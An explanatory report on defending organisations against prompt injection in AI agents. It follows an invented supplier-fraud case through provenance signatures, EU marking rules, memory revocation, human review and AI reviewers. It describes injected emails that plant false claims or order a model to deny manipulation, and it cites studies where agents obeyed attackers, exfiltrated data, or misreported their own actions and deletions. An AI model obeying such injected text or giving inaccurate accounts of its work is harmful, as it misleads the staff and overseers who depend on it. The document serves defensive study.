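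The simulation used no language models, so it can't show how much real work a company would lose. The FIDES results give some idea, since checks cut the basic agent's success on Slack tasks from 93% to 20%. Jiang and colleagues also cite a benchmark of changing tasks, none of which CaMeL completed, though that test was automated and CaMeL sometimes relies on asking the user.

More precise labels could reduce the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much of the untrusted text survives in an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which inputs affected an answer and repeats the request with only those. Both approaches reduce certainty, because a wrong estimate could drop a label that mattered.

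Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. For untrusted data, this means having a person or another source confirm it, as with PerMIT's confirmation screen and Louck's two sources. People who get too many confirmation requests start approving them without reading, and one careless approval removes the label from the Northfield account.

### False answers that lead to no agent action

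The guarantee in Louck's paper covers only the agent's consequential actions. An untrusted memory can still shape what the agent tells a person, and Louck reports that such false answers remained common under every defence, including TMA-NM. The system is meant to show where the information came from, but it doesn't stop the answer.

FIDES similarly treats replies to the user as harmless unless a developer adds a check. *SPA* (2026), a related system for agents that keep information between requests, also checks each item before showing it to the user. An email assistant can't make that check very strict, because most of what its users want to read comes from outside. PerMIT keeps unconfirmed text away from the main model, but the model can repeat a false statement once someone confirms it.

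In the Northfield example, the check can stop a payment agent from making the transfer, but not a clerk who reads the ticket and types the account number into the bank's website. The agent takes no action in that case, so none of these systems has anything to block. The untrusted label may still be in the database, but it helps only if the bank's software receives it or the ticket shows it to the clerk.

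## Labels, signatures and recall of finished documents

The labels inside an agent system help only readers whose software can read them. Once someone pastes the Northfield ticket into an email or saves it as a PDF, the next reader needs a mark that stays with the text. A company can also keep records that let it find and withdraw false documents.

### What a digital signature proves

Suppose the manufacturer's harness signs every ticket the assistant writes. The harness holds a secret private key, and anyone can look up the matching public key. Signing and checking work as follows:

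1. The harness runs the ticket through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. It signs the code with the private key and attaches the signature to the ticket.
3. The clerk's software computes the code again from the text it received.
4. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches this code.
5. It looks in a trusted list to confirm that the key belongs to the manufacturer.

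If every check succeeds, the clerk knows that the text came from a system holding the manufacturer's key and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against someone who edits the ticket in the database or sends a fake one from outside. It doesn't protect against the Northfield fraudster, who influenced the text before the harness signed it, so the false ticket still gets a valid signature.

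If a colleague corrects the ticket in a program that can't sign, the corrected text will fail the signature check, while old copies of the false version will still pass.

A harness can sign a record of how a file was made, as well as the text itself. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for such records. A record can include the time, the tools, any use of AI and the earlier files used to make the new one, which the standard calls ingredients. If the record listed the email as an ingredient, the clerk could at least see that the ticket drew on outside material.

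C2PA states that this information can't establish whether content is true. The core standard identifies the software or device that signed, not the person using it. Software checks an ingredient's own record when someone adds the ingredient, but the finished file usually doesn't contain the ingredient itself, so later readers have to rely on the result of that first check.

### How marks survive copying and summarising

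Signed metadata is one of several marks a document can carry. The last two columns of this table are inferences from how each mark works, not test results.

| Mark | What it shows | After copying and pasting | After a model summarises the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General "made with AI" label | AI produced some or all of the text | Lost unless the person copies the label too | Usually lost |
| Signed metadata, such as C2PA | What issued the text, and that it is unchanged | May survive a complete copy, but a partial copy fails the check | Doesn't cover the new text |
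| Watermark in the wording | A particular model probably wrote the text | Survives in long passages | Probably lost if another model writes the summary |
| Signed build record | Which code and process produced a software file | Valid for an exact copy of the file, not for a pasted excerpt | Lost |
| Record for each claim | Where the claim came from and whether anyone checked it | Survives if the receiving system has fields for it | Survives if software attaches it to the new text |

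C2PA began with images and video, but version 2.4 of the standard has three methods for text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three. On a web page, the signed record or a link to it goes in the page's code. In source code and similar files, it goes in a comment or header. In plain text, it becomes a string of invisible characters at the end, drawn from a set of 256, one for each possible byte value. These characters stay with the text when someone copies all of it.

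Office workers often copy only part of a signed note. If they copy just the first paragraph, they leave behind the invisible characters that hold the signature. The last paragraph carries those characters with it, but the signature no longer matches the text. Pasting two signed notes into one document gives it two signed records, which Encypher's checking tool reports as a fault.

The plain-text method also conflicts with Unicode, the standard that defines the characters computers use. Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text* that C2PA uses invisible characters in a way the standard doesn't allow, though they thought this was unlikely to disrupt searching or display. Security filters could cause more trouble, because attackers and spammers also hide text in invisible characters. A cautious harness may delete all such characters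 from incoming email, which would also remove the signature.

A watermark uses a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words instead of invisible characters. A one-line ticket has very few words in which to form that pattern. *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), an expert-written draft of a European code on marking AI content, notes that marking very short texts would reduce their quality and asks for advice on how to handle them.

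Software projects already use signed build records. The download page for Encypher's library has one for version 2.1.0, which lists the file's hash, the exact version of the source code, an entry in a public log and the automated process that built the file. A developer can use the record to confirm that the file came from that code. The record would still be valid if a compromised session had added a false comment to the code.

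The clerk could learn what to do about Northfield only from the record for each claim, which might read "source: outside email; checked: no". But Hu found that some models drop such fields when they summarise, so ordinary software would have to store the record separately and attach it to each new version.

### Marking duties in the EU AI Act

Since August, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems, but not companies that use them, to put a machine-readable mark on much AI-generated text. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left most transparency duties in place, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 August as the start of the marking duty for new systems and 2 December, which has also passed,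 as the deadline for systems already on the market.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain which texts need a mark. Applied to the kinds of record an assistant writes, they give roughly this result:

| Text | Does it need a machine-readable mark? |
|---|---|
| Summary of an email thread for an employee | Yes, the guidelines name AI-generated summaries |
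| Ticket or note that employees read | Probably |
| Message or memory entry that only other agents read | No |
| Source code and the comments that form part of it | No |
| Single words and short labels | No |

The European Commission exempts some internal business output, but it is unclear whether the ticket qualifies. The text must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the organisation may read it, and it must stay inside the company. A ticket about bank details might meet the last two conditions, but it is hard to describe as technical.

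Even full compliance would help the clerk little. The required mark shows that AI generated the text, but the guidelines don't require providers to keep a complete history of its origins. The mark can also be invisible to people. The Act requires visible labels for deepfakes and for some text published to inform the public, but an internal ticket doesn't fall into either category.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on 10 June. According to the law firm PLMJ, companies that sign the code can use digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and watermarks that are hard to remove. They can also log their systems' output so that others can later check whether a text came from those systems. Logging suits text best, but it isn't sufficient by itself.

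IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026) also quotes a commitment in the code to keep existing metadata marks, where technically feasible, when an AI system turns marked content into something new, such as a summary. If providers honour this, a text could stay marked as AI-written through several rewrites, but any record of whether someone had checked its claims could still be lost in the first rewrite.

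### How labels change readers' judgement

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a general AI label with a panel showing how many of a text's claims had support, such as "5/5". In the study, 81 people rated three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the summaries were false but well written, including one about an invented "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one summary with no mark, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one beside the panel.

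| What the reader saw | Average rating, false text | Average rating, true text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Number of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a mark, people could not tell true from false. The banner helped somewhat, and the count of verified claims helped much more.

Zhang and colleagues describe a "transparency penalty", in which readers trust accurate text less once they learn that AI wrote it. The evidence comes mainly from earlier work, such as an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or written by people. Zhang and colleagues' own study doesn't show the penalty, since true texts scored higher with the banner than without it. But that comparison is weak because the unmarked true text was always about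 quantum computing, while the true texts with the banner were about silk or matcha, so the topic may explain part of the difference. Other experiments they cite had mixed results, including one on health content that found no significant overall effect.

The penalty matters for workplace records because a general label appears on both accurate and false tickets. If an assistant writes every ticket in the queue, the label can make the clerk more suspicious of all of them, but it can't help the clerk tell the Northfield ticket from the rest.

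The large effect of the verified-claims panel depended on the panel always being right. The researchers set it by hand, showing full support for true texts and none for false ones. They also built a program to calculate the panel's score automatically, and tested how well it separated false answers from true ones in a set of 200 AI answers. The program scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Counting supporting web sources alone scored 0.47. The most useful part of the program, which asks the model the same question five times and looks for contradictions, scored 0.60.

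That part would probably miss a manipulated summary, because an attack can produce the same false statement every time, as Forcepoint's forged thread did. A web search also wouldn't show whether someone had phoned Northfield.

The study didn't test what happens when the panel shows a false claim as verified, but lists this as a next step. Readers rated verified texts about 8 out of 10, so a wrong "verified" mark could do more harm than no mark. A safer design for tickets would show a claim as unchecked until a named person or system records a check.

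### Finding everything a session produced

If the fraud comes to light, the company needs to find every record that depends on the false claim. This is possible if each record has an identifier and a list of the records it came from, called its parents. Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, built a recovery method on this idea for an agent's stored notes and summaries:

1. An investigator gives the system the identifier of a suspicious item, such as a malicious file.
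2. The system follows the links forward to find every stored record that depends on it.
3. It revokes those records so that the agent no longer uses them.
4. It reruns the steps that wrote them, leaving out the bad input, so that useful facts from other sources return.
5. If it can't safely rerun only those steps, it restores an earlier copy of the memory and redoes all the later work.

Uyar compared this method with simpler ones in a simulation of eight task sequences. These are the results for a memory made of separate notes:

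| Method | Did the attack still work? | Later questions about saved facts answered correctly | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the bad source or reset the memory | No | 0% | 8 |
| Revoke the affected records, without rerunning | No | 0% | 8 |
| Restore an earlier copy and redo later work | No | 75% | 17 |
| Revoke and selectively rerun | No | 75% | 9 |

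Revoking records stopped the attack but also removed good facts. Rerunning only the affected steps recovered most of those facts with about half the work of redoing everything. When the memory was a single running summary, selective rerunning never worked safely, and the system always had to restore an earlier copy. A running summary mixes good and bad content, which is a practical reason to store separate notes instead.

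In a small test with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, the attack persisted in all six runs without recovery and in none of the six runs with it. The saved facts survived in all six recovered runs. But Uyar told the system which item was bad, and a company would have to identify it before starting recovery.

### A trace of the Northfield ticket

Suppose the real Northfield asks why nobody has paid its invoice, and investigators identify the email and the session that read it. With complete records, they could produce this invented list:

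| Identifier | Record | Parents | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| E17 | The fraudster's email | None, came from outside | Blocks further use but keeps a copy as evidence |
| S40 | The assistant's session | E17 and 39 other emails | Saves the log and treats all its output as suspect |
| T81 | The Northfield ticket | S40 | Withdraws it and issues a correction |
| T82 to T85 | Four other tickets | S40 | Compares each with the original emails |
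| N12, version 3 | The stored supplier note | T81 and N12, version 2 | Rebuilds the note without T81 |
| P9 | The payment | N12, version 3 | Calls the bank |
| R5 | A supplier report sent to an auditor | N12, version 3, and other notes | Sends the auditor a correction |

Starting with the whole session adds work because it includes four more tickets that may be accurate. Starting with only the Northfield ticket would save that work, but the email might also have influenced something else the assistant wrote. Uyar's method guarantees a clean memory only if the starting list includes every compromised item and the parent links are complete. If a clerk retyped the ticket into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet has no link to T81, so investigators should also search for the fraudster's account number.

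Before cleaning anything, an organisation has to contain the agent and preserve the evidence. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends withdrawing the agent's access credentials, blocking outgoing connections, pausing its queues and saving its logs and memory. Deleting the bad note first may destroy the evidence of how it got there. *AIR* (2026) builds a similar process into the agent's software, which checks for incidents while the agent works, contains them, repairs the damage and tries to prevent a repeat.

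### Why withdrawn records can come back

Asking an agent to clean its own memory is unreliable. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted harmful content in the memories of 24 combinations of model, harness and memory system, and later gave each agent a neutral request to repair its memory. A repair counted only if the harmful content was gone and every necessary good memory remained. Agents succeeded in 56.1% of the cases where the attack had entered memory. The researchers checked the stored memory rather than relying on agents' claims to have deleted something.

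Marking a record as withdrawn may not be enough either. Many memory systems keep outdated facts for auditing and only mark them as invalid. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five such systems with an old company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1 million, and the new one forbade it.

None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, one recorded it but did not expose it to the application, and others recorded it but still returned the old policy. Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with one setting changed returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. They could not tell which policy was current because they received the text without its status. Shen and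 colleagues built a guard that checks each record's status when the agent reads it. The guard works when the memory system provides the status or the two records clearly conflict.

Scanning memory for suspicious text cannot replace records of where each entry came from. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 planted entries. The test scored each method from 0 to 1 on how much bad content it removed, how much good content it kept and whether the bad content returned. Standard content detectors scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing, because the planted entries were false but plausible. Source records helped most, though the developers designed both the test and the format for those records.

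Research on recovery is still sparse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to undo changes, and it found no figures for the success or cost of recovery after corruption. In November, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) classed only 2 of 452 proposed safeguards as recovery measures. The tests by Uyar and by Chen and colleagues add some evidence, but they use artificial cases and cover only an agent's own memory.

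### Copies outside the company

The company can't delete the report on the auditor's computer or reverse a payment by editing a note. Uyar's method excludes such outside effects. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another system for restoring memory that also excludes them. It also describes a design that uses cryptography to make records derived from a deleted source unreadable, but this works only for derived records the system knows about. Someone who has already copied the text out can still read it.

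A signature can make a copy held outside the company more misleading once the report is withdrawn. An auditor who checks the signature will find it still valid, because nobody has changed the text. To learn of the withdrawal, the auditor would have to look up the report's identifier with the company or receive a correction.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that an organisation state which affected records it repaired and tested, and which it could not reach. For Northfield, the unreachable records would include the auditor's copy and anything the auditor's AI assistant had written from it. The assistant's texts may omit the ticket's identifier, so the correction should quote the false account number, which recipients can search for in their own files.

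## Designing the human review step

Recalling a false record takes work and can't reach every copy, so it is better to catch the record before anyone acts on it. Suppose the manufacturer asks a reviewer to approve each ticket before the finance team uses it. The Northfield ticket would contain "confirmed by phone" whether or not anyone had phoned, so a reviewer who reads only the ticket can't tell whether the call happened. Experience helps when a false statement conflicts with something the reviewer can see or already knows, but this one fits the rest of the record.

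A useful review must add information that comes from outside the ticket and that the attacker does not control. Five procedures are meant to add such information or to measure how well reviewers add it.

| Procedure | Where the idea or evidence comes from | Would it expose the false phone call? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the original source beside each claim | Studies of AI answers | It would show that an outsider made the claim, but not whether anyone phoned |
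| Decide before seeing the AI's version | Medicine and research on decisions | Only if the reviewer reads the email first and doubts it |
| Confirm critical fields through a separate channel | Payment controls | Yes, if the reviewer uses contact details the company already had |
| Plant known errors | Airport security screening | No, it measures how many errors reviewers catch |
| Add a second reader who can't see the first verdict | Medicine | Only if one of the readers looks beyond the ticket |

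### Opening the source beside each claim

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of supporting material helps people find errors. Its 162 participants checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, three passages that a search program had picked from it, or another model's explanation of the answer.

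| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Correct judgements consist of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while acceptances consist of right and wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers, so if exactly 30% were wrong:

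share of wrong answers caught = ½ × (1 + (correct judgements − acceptances) / 0.3)

People who saw the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors. The three groups still did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because someone who accepts nearly every answer is right about the 70% that are correct. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more balanced explanation might do less harm. Their participants also had no professional stake in the result.

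The passages have to be on the same screen as the claim, because people seldom follow links. In a study of 12 students, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that even in the AI system with the most engagement, references had a click rate of only about 12%. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites work in which people were more likely to use evidence when it was built into the page, for example behind a dropdown button. Links can still help, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources.

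None of this helps much when the attacker wrote the source. A reviewer who compares the Northfield ticket with the email will see the phone call mentioned in both and approve the ticket. The comparison shows only that the assistant copied the claim accurately. A search program that picks passages by matching words, as in the experiment, would probably select the forged sentence and leave out the sender's address. The screen should therefore show both the passage and who wrote it.

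A reviewer needs to see the original source because the agent's log can be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One person believed the log when it showed that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. The researchers later designed a clearer display, and another 12 people found errors faster with it. Their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, however, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

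### Deciding before seeing the AI's version

A suggested answer can strongly influence even an expert's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A reviewer who decides on an answer before seeing the suggestion at least has their own judgement to compare with it.

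Tests of this procedure have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single, separate decisions. But three similar methods did not reduce bias in a 373-person study on the risk of violence in psychiatry.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, also found no clear advantage in diagnosing cases before consulting an AI system. The doctors who diagnosed first scored 82% and those who could consult the AI from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI system scored at least 87% by itself, so following it usually helped. The trial can't show which order is safer when an attacker has manipulated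 the AI.

The doctors also seemed to influence the AI system. When they gave it their own answers along with the case, its supposedly independent analysis appeared to follow those answers. A company that uses a model for a second opinion should therefore keep the reviewer's opinion out of the model's input.

To decide first, someone reviewing a ticket would have to read the email and write down what the ticket should contain before opening it. That uses up most of the time the assistant saved, so a company could do it for only a few tickets. It would also fail if the reviewer believed the email.

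### Confirming critical fields through a separate channel

The reviewer can settle the Northfield question by phoning the supplier. The number has to come from the company's own supplier register, because the fraudster may have put a false one in the email. Confirming by email is less reliable, because a criminal who has broken into Northfield's mailbox could answer. The reviewer could also ask the colleague who supposedly made the first call.

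Asking the assistant to confirm its own claim does not provide a separate check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of how people question AI answers, points out that a request for confirmation can go back to the system that made the claim. In the Northfield case, the assistant would probably look up the ticket or the stored note and confirm that the call took place.

The closest controlled test concerns a separate record of the agent's actions, not a phone call. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction made the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name both looked fine, so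 only the file's history showed the problem.

Each volunteer used one of four screens to judge six harmful and six legitimate requests. The evidence on the two most detailed screens represented a trusted program's records rather than the agent's own description of its work.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
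| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the effect added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of the requests they saw were harmful, and reviewers who rarely see an attack may do worse.

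A screen like this could show the reviewer that "the new account number comes from an outside email", which is a much better warning than a link to the email. It still couldn't show whether anyone had phoned to confirm the number.

### Planting known errors

A company can't tell from its approval records how many false tickets its reviewers miss. Airport security has a similar problem, so its software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends the same kind of test for people who approve an agent's work. The company gives reviewers harmless test proposals that contain a serious mistake. If a reviewer approves one, the company blocks it before it takes effect. The company also records how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

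Suppose a company plants 20 false tickets over a few months and reviewers catch 14, or 70%. If they found 7 real false tickets in the same period, the best estimate is that there were 10 (7 ÷ 0.7) and 3 got through. With only 20 planted tickets, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 48 to 85%. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A planted ticket with an obviously wrong currency would test how well reviewers spot careless mistakes, but catching a ticket like the Northfield one takes a different skill.

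Planted errors can also show which steps people skip. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave a drug in a simulation with eight built-in errors and hazards. They typically handled six correctly but carried out just one of seven required double-check steps, and only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

Planting tickets carries a risk because each planted ticket is a false record. If a later session copies one into a note before anyone withdraws it, the company has put false content into its own notes. The system should keep planted tickets away from other agents and track their identifiers until it has removed them.

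### A second reader who has not seen the first verdict

Breast screening provides the largest body of evidence on second readers. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements using records of 1,119,191 women. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had asked for further tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they couldn't. If the first reader had found nothing, the second asked for tests about 2.3% of the time either way.

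Seeing an alarm from the first reader thus influenced the second reader, but seeing an all-clear did not. The cancer detection rate was similar under both arrangements. The comparison was observational, and the centres probably differed in other ways, since first readers also asked for fewer tests where the second reader couldn't see their decision.

Adding an independent reader catches more problems and causes more false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covered 99,013 screenings. The first reader's decisions led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader found 82 more by recalling another 612 women, so about seven in eight of the extra recalls found no cancer.

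Independence is hard to keep up in routine work. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* found that hospital nurses did more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of those checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation in children's units, calls the required second signature "performative at best". One nurse explained that a dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

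Two reviewers who each read only the Northfield ticket would both approve it, so the second review would provide no further check. The second reviewer should start from the email and the supplier register, and compare results with the first reviewer only after reaching a decision.

### Which tickets to check

Suppose the assistant opens 200 tickets a day and each takes 3 minutes to review properly. In 30 of them, the assistant changes a payee, an amount, a deadline or a permission.

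- Checking every ticket: 200 × 3 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours
- Checking only the 30: 30 × 3 = 90 minutes

The selection saves 8.5 hours. If the company spent that time on the same 30 tickets, each would get another 17 minutes, enough for a phone call. Medicine offers some support for concentrating effort this way. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed Italian hospital units for newborns and found that double-checking only high-risk drugs during preparation detected errors more effectively than checking all drugs. A survey can't show that the selection caused the difference, since the units may have differed in other ways.

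The selection misses any false ticket among the other 170. A ticket can do harm without changing any of the four fields, for example by reporting that a code review found no problems. It can also leave out a deadline, which doesn't register as a change. An attacker who knows the rule could also use an unchecked ticket to make a later change of account look expected.

Checking 10 of the remaining 170 tickets at random would take another half hour. If only one of the 170 is false, the sample has a 6% chance of including it. Random checks can therefore help find a fault that affects many tickets, but they will usually miss an attack that falsifies only one.

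The company also has to decide what selects the tickets for human review. If the assistant labels its own tickets as critical or routine, an attacker can try to influence the label. An ordinary program that compares each ticket's account number with the supplier register is harder to manipulate, provided the number is in a field the program can read.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer could check all 200 tickets. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether leading models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Using several different models therefore helps, but they can all miss the same omission.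 Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up across systems.

An AI reviewer usually works from evidence that someone else supplies and may not question it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, examined this in October with models that audit code for security flaws. The models received code with notes from an analysis program, which the researchers sometimes falsified. The false notes described either a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). Reading the code was enough to disprove most of these notes.

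The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. False assurances lowered the flaw detection rate by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

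The model could disprove most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it rejected 76% of them and 79% of the false alarms. It seems that an alarm prompts a search, while an assurance suggests that someone has already checked. The words "confirmed by phone" are this kind of assurance, and several of the monitors Hu tested also approved bare claims of authorisation.

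Liu and Gao then tried several ways to make the models more careful. These are the results for deepseek-chat on flawed code with false assurances.

| Change to the review | Effect on flaws detected |
|---|---|
| Print the cited line of code beside each note | No effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | From 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on new code |
| Judge the code before seeing the notes | Up 5 points |
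| Check each claim in a separate request and remove those the code disproves | Up 6 points |
| Check each claim in a separate request and list those the code disproves | From 59% to 72% in development, and from 54% to 66% in the final test |

Showing the source did not work even though the printed line contradicted the note, so models may ignore a source link much as people do. Only the separate check with a list of disproved claims still worked in the final test, for which the researchers had fixed the method and hypothesis in advance. The check did no harm when the notes were true. With a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could have been due to chance.

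These results concern short pieces of code, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. They still suggest a sensible design for tickets, in which a model checks each extracted claim in a fresh request before another model judges the whole ticket. In the study, the checking model could also answer that the code didn't settle a claim. That is the right answer for the Northfield phone call, and the system should then send the ticket to a person.

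Tickets also differ from code in that the evidence may contain the attack. A reviewing model that opens the fraudster's email reads the same hostile text the assistant read, so its verdict needs as much protection as the original ticket.

### False alarms and approval fatigue

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common false tickets are. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI system that checked published AI papers caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and 83% of the problems it reported in 60 other papers were real. But those papers contained more than four confirmed mistakes each. Suppose instead that 2 of 200 tickets are false, and that an AI reviewer catches 60% of false tickets and wrongly flags 5% of accurate ones:

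- Correct alarms: 2 × 0.60 = 1.2
- False alarms: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9

Only about one alarm in nine would be correct, so staff who investigate them will soon expect the next one to be false.

People who have to approve an agent's actions already show this pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and user review contributed to the problems in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that such a record may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

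Agent vendors have few good remedies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a reviewing model that users have little or no control over. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two methods, approving a whole plan at once, which reduces prompts, and asking only about risky actions. When the paper appeared in May, none of the products it reviewed used the second method. A company can apply a simple version of that method without waiting for the vendor, by selecting 30 tickets out of 200 for review.

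### Who is responsible

A person's approval often decides who gets the blame if something goes wrong. In *ARISMA*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) propose rules for using AI in reviews of scientific literature. People must be able to override the system and must remain accountable for every consequential decision. The rules also require a log of what the AI did and evidence that it performs well enough for the task. Moghaddam and Alipour based the rules on earlier research and consultations with 21 specialists, but have not shown that the rules reduce errors.

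Holding reviewers accountable is fair only if they have the means to check what they approve. A clerk with 20 seconds per ticket and no access to the email can't detect the Northfield fraud, and the clerk's signature mainly protects whoever designed the process. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent in practice acts with more freedom than the company's policy allows.

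The approval record should describe the check, as in "Called Northfield on the number in the supplier register at 14:10", so that the next reader can rely on it. That reader can't tell from "approved" alone whether the reviewer phoned the supplier or only glanced at the request. The reviewer is responsible for making the call, and the manager who sets the number of tickets per hour is responsible for leaving enough time for it.

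## Asking the model whether its session was tampered with

The manufacturer can closely review only some tickets, but the assistant that wrote them has read the emails behind all of them. So at the end of each session, the manufacturer could ask the assistant whether its material contained any attempt to manipulate it. Asking takes a few seconds and doesn't require a reviewer.

The model's answer is hard to trust because it comes from the session under suspicion. An email that gets the assistant to write "confirmed by phone" can also contain an instruction to deny any manipulation, much as the hidden text in Gibney's test contained an instruction not to mention the notice. Even without such an instruction, an assistant that accepted the phone call as fact would find nothing to report.

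A self-report is a model's statement about whether someone manipulated its session or altered its earlier output. It can draw on three abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

| Ability | What it would mean in the Northfield case |
|---|---|
| Noticing an injection while reading | The assistant recognises that an outsider's email is telling it what to record |
| Recognising altered output | The assistant recognises that someone changed its ticket after it wrote it |
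| Telling the user | The assistant puts a warning where the clerk or the security team will see it |

### How often models warn

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models long computer tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing documentation, and hid attacks in files, settings and terminal output. They collected 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without a defence. In the undefended runs, the agents followed the attacker 19.6% of the time on average, and no model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of its runs. Most attacks therefore failed without an explicit refusal that might have alerted someone.

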